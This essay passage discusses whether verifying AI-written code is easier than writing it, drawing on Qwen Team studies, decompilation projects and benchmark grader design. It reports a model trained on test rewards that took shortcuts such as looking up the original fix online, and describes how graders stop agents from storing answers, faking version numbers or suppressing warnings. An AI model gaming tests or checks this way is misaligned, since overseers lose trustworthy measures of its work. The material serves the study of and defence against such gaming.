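Users often can't state everything they want until they see a result that lacks it. The Qwen Team studied conversations in which senior software engineers used a coding assistant for their daily work. A language model labelled each of the engineers' replies after the first request. The engineers objected to the assistant's work in 20.0% of these replies, approved of it in 3.5%, and were neutral in the rest. About a fifth of the objections arose because the assistant had misunderstood the request.

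User feedback can reveal misunderstandings that an agent's own tests would repeat, but it is incomplete and arrives after the work is done. A neutral reply may mean the user was satisfied or hadn't yet noticed a problem.

Unclear requests also affect tasks that come with tests. In tasks built from GitHub projects, the Qwen Team found requests that depended on private Slack discussions, and tests that required the original developer's spelling mistakes. Tasks that a model never solved were more likely to have such defects, so a score of zero can mean that the task is defective rather than hard.

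Research directions are also difficult to judge because testing them can be slow. NOTA6 repeats Wei's example that somebody can propose a new hypothesis quickly but may need years to test it. An agent loop can check whether a change lowers an error rate on a fixed set of examples, but not whether that error was worth studying. When a team chooses one project over another, it never sees the results of the project it turned down.

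### Is checking still easier than producing?

The Qwen Team argues that checking code has become harder than writing it. Models can now write complex programs easily, but every automatic check covers only part of what a person wants. The team wants checks that are cheap enough to use widely, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to exploit. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what users want. Language models can judge more of it, but stronger models learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful to what users want and hard to exploit, but they are too slow and expensive to use widely.

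Training widens the gap because a model learns to exploit whatever the check misses. The Qwen Team trained a model with tests as the reward and monitored it for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. The model passed 77.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, but more than half of those passes involved a flagged shortcut. When the team penalised shortcuts during training, the share of tasks passed without one rose from 36.5% to 65.0%, while the share passed using one fell from 41.4% to 0.7%.

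The monitor that supplied the penalties also counted the shortcuts, so the drop in shortcuts could be partly due to the monitor missing some. A flagged patch may also be correct, since copying the right fix produces working code. But the results show that a rising test score can hide a change in how a model gets its answers.

Wei accepts that some claims, such as the facts in an article, take longer to check than to write. But people can make checking faster by preparing in advance. A mathematics problem is easy to grade once somebody has written the answer key, and a program is easier to check once it has thorough tests. This preparation can then be reused for every later attempt. Bun's test suite existed before the port and was used to check every version the agents produced.

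Better models can also help people build better checks. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that flaws in benchmarks had recently become easier to detect.

Wei and the Qwen Team are partly measuring different things. Wei's comparison works best once an oracle exists, while the Qwen Team also counts the effort of finding out what users want and keeping the check ahead of the model. Heumann's project supports both views. Comparing bytes was far easier than reconstructing the game, as Wei would expect. But Wei also suggests that anyone can tell with a few clicks whether an app like Instagram works, and after a month Heumann's game would have passed that kind of inspection, which covers only a few inputs. Checking that a program is right for every input, including those an attacker would choose, can be much harder than writing it.

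The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide every question of a given kind about what other programs do. This rules out a universal checker, but an agent can still prove that a particular program is correct, as agents did for the faster Lean functions.

So checking is still easier where a trusted program, a good test suite or an exact specification already exists. The Qwen Team's argument is stronger for new behaviour that nobody has described precisely.

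### Building an oracle

A team can often move a task into a stronger class by building an oracle before the agent starts, usually from an old program. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that the method behind game decompilation also suits old bank software. Comparing the old and new versions turns a vague request to modernise a system into a port with a reference program. Carlini similarly used GCC as a reference to isolate faults in the new C compiler.

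CodeReport Global recommends starting both programs from the same state and comparing everything that matters to users, including saved files, network requests and error messages. The team should also use the same clock time and random numbers in both runs, because otherwise two correct programs could give different results. The comparison will miss regressions if it ignores too many differences, but it may reject good code if it requires identical bytes.

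Software upgrades need a different approach because the new version is supposed to behave differently. The benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) uses public test suites for some of these tasks, so an agent could store the expected answers. The graders therefore also run altered copies of the tests. For Ethereum, a blockchain network, they change account balances and computation limits, which changes the correct answers.

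For other upgrades, the graders start the application and read the version from the running program, because an agent could write a new version number in a settings file without upgrading anything. They also record warnings about outdated functions inside the running program, where the agent can't switch them off, so the agent has to stop using those functions to pass. The agent's code can't read the expected answers or change the score, and a step scores zero if fewer tests run than planned.

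Even a good oracle checks only what somebody decided to include. Keles points out that two people would probably not write the same tests for the same system. A byte-for-byte match doesn't check local variable names or source comments, because the compiler leaves them out of the finished program, so a function could match perfectly and still be almost impossible to read.

An old program also can't show which of its behaviours people still want. Heumann's team postponed plans to fix bugs and port the game to Linux and macOS so it could concentrate on reproducing the original. An exact match is the wrong check for those changes, because even a correct bug fix changes the bytes.
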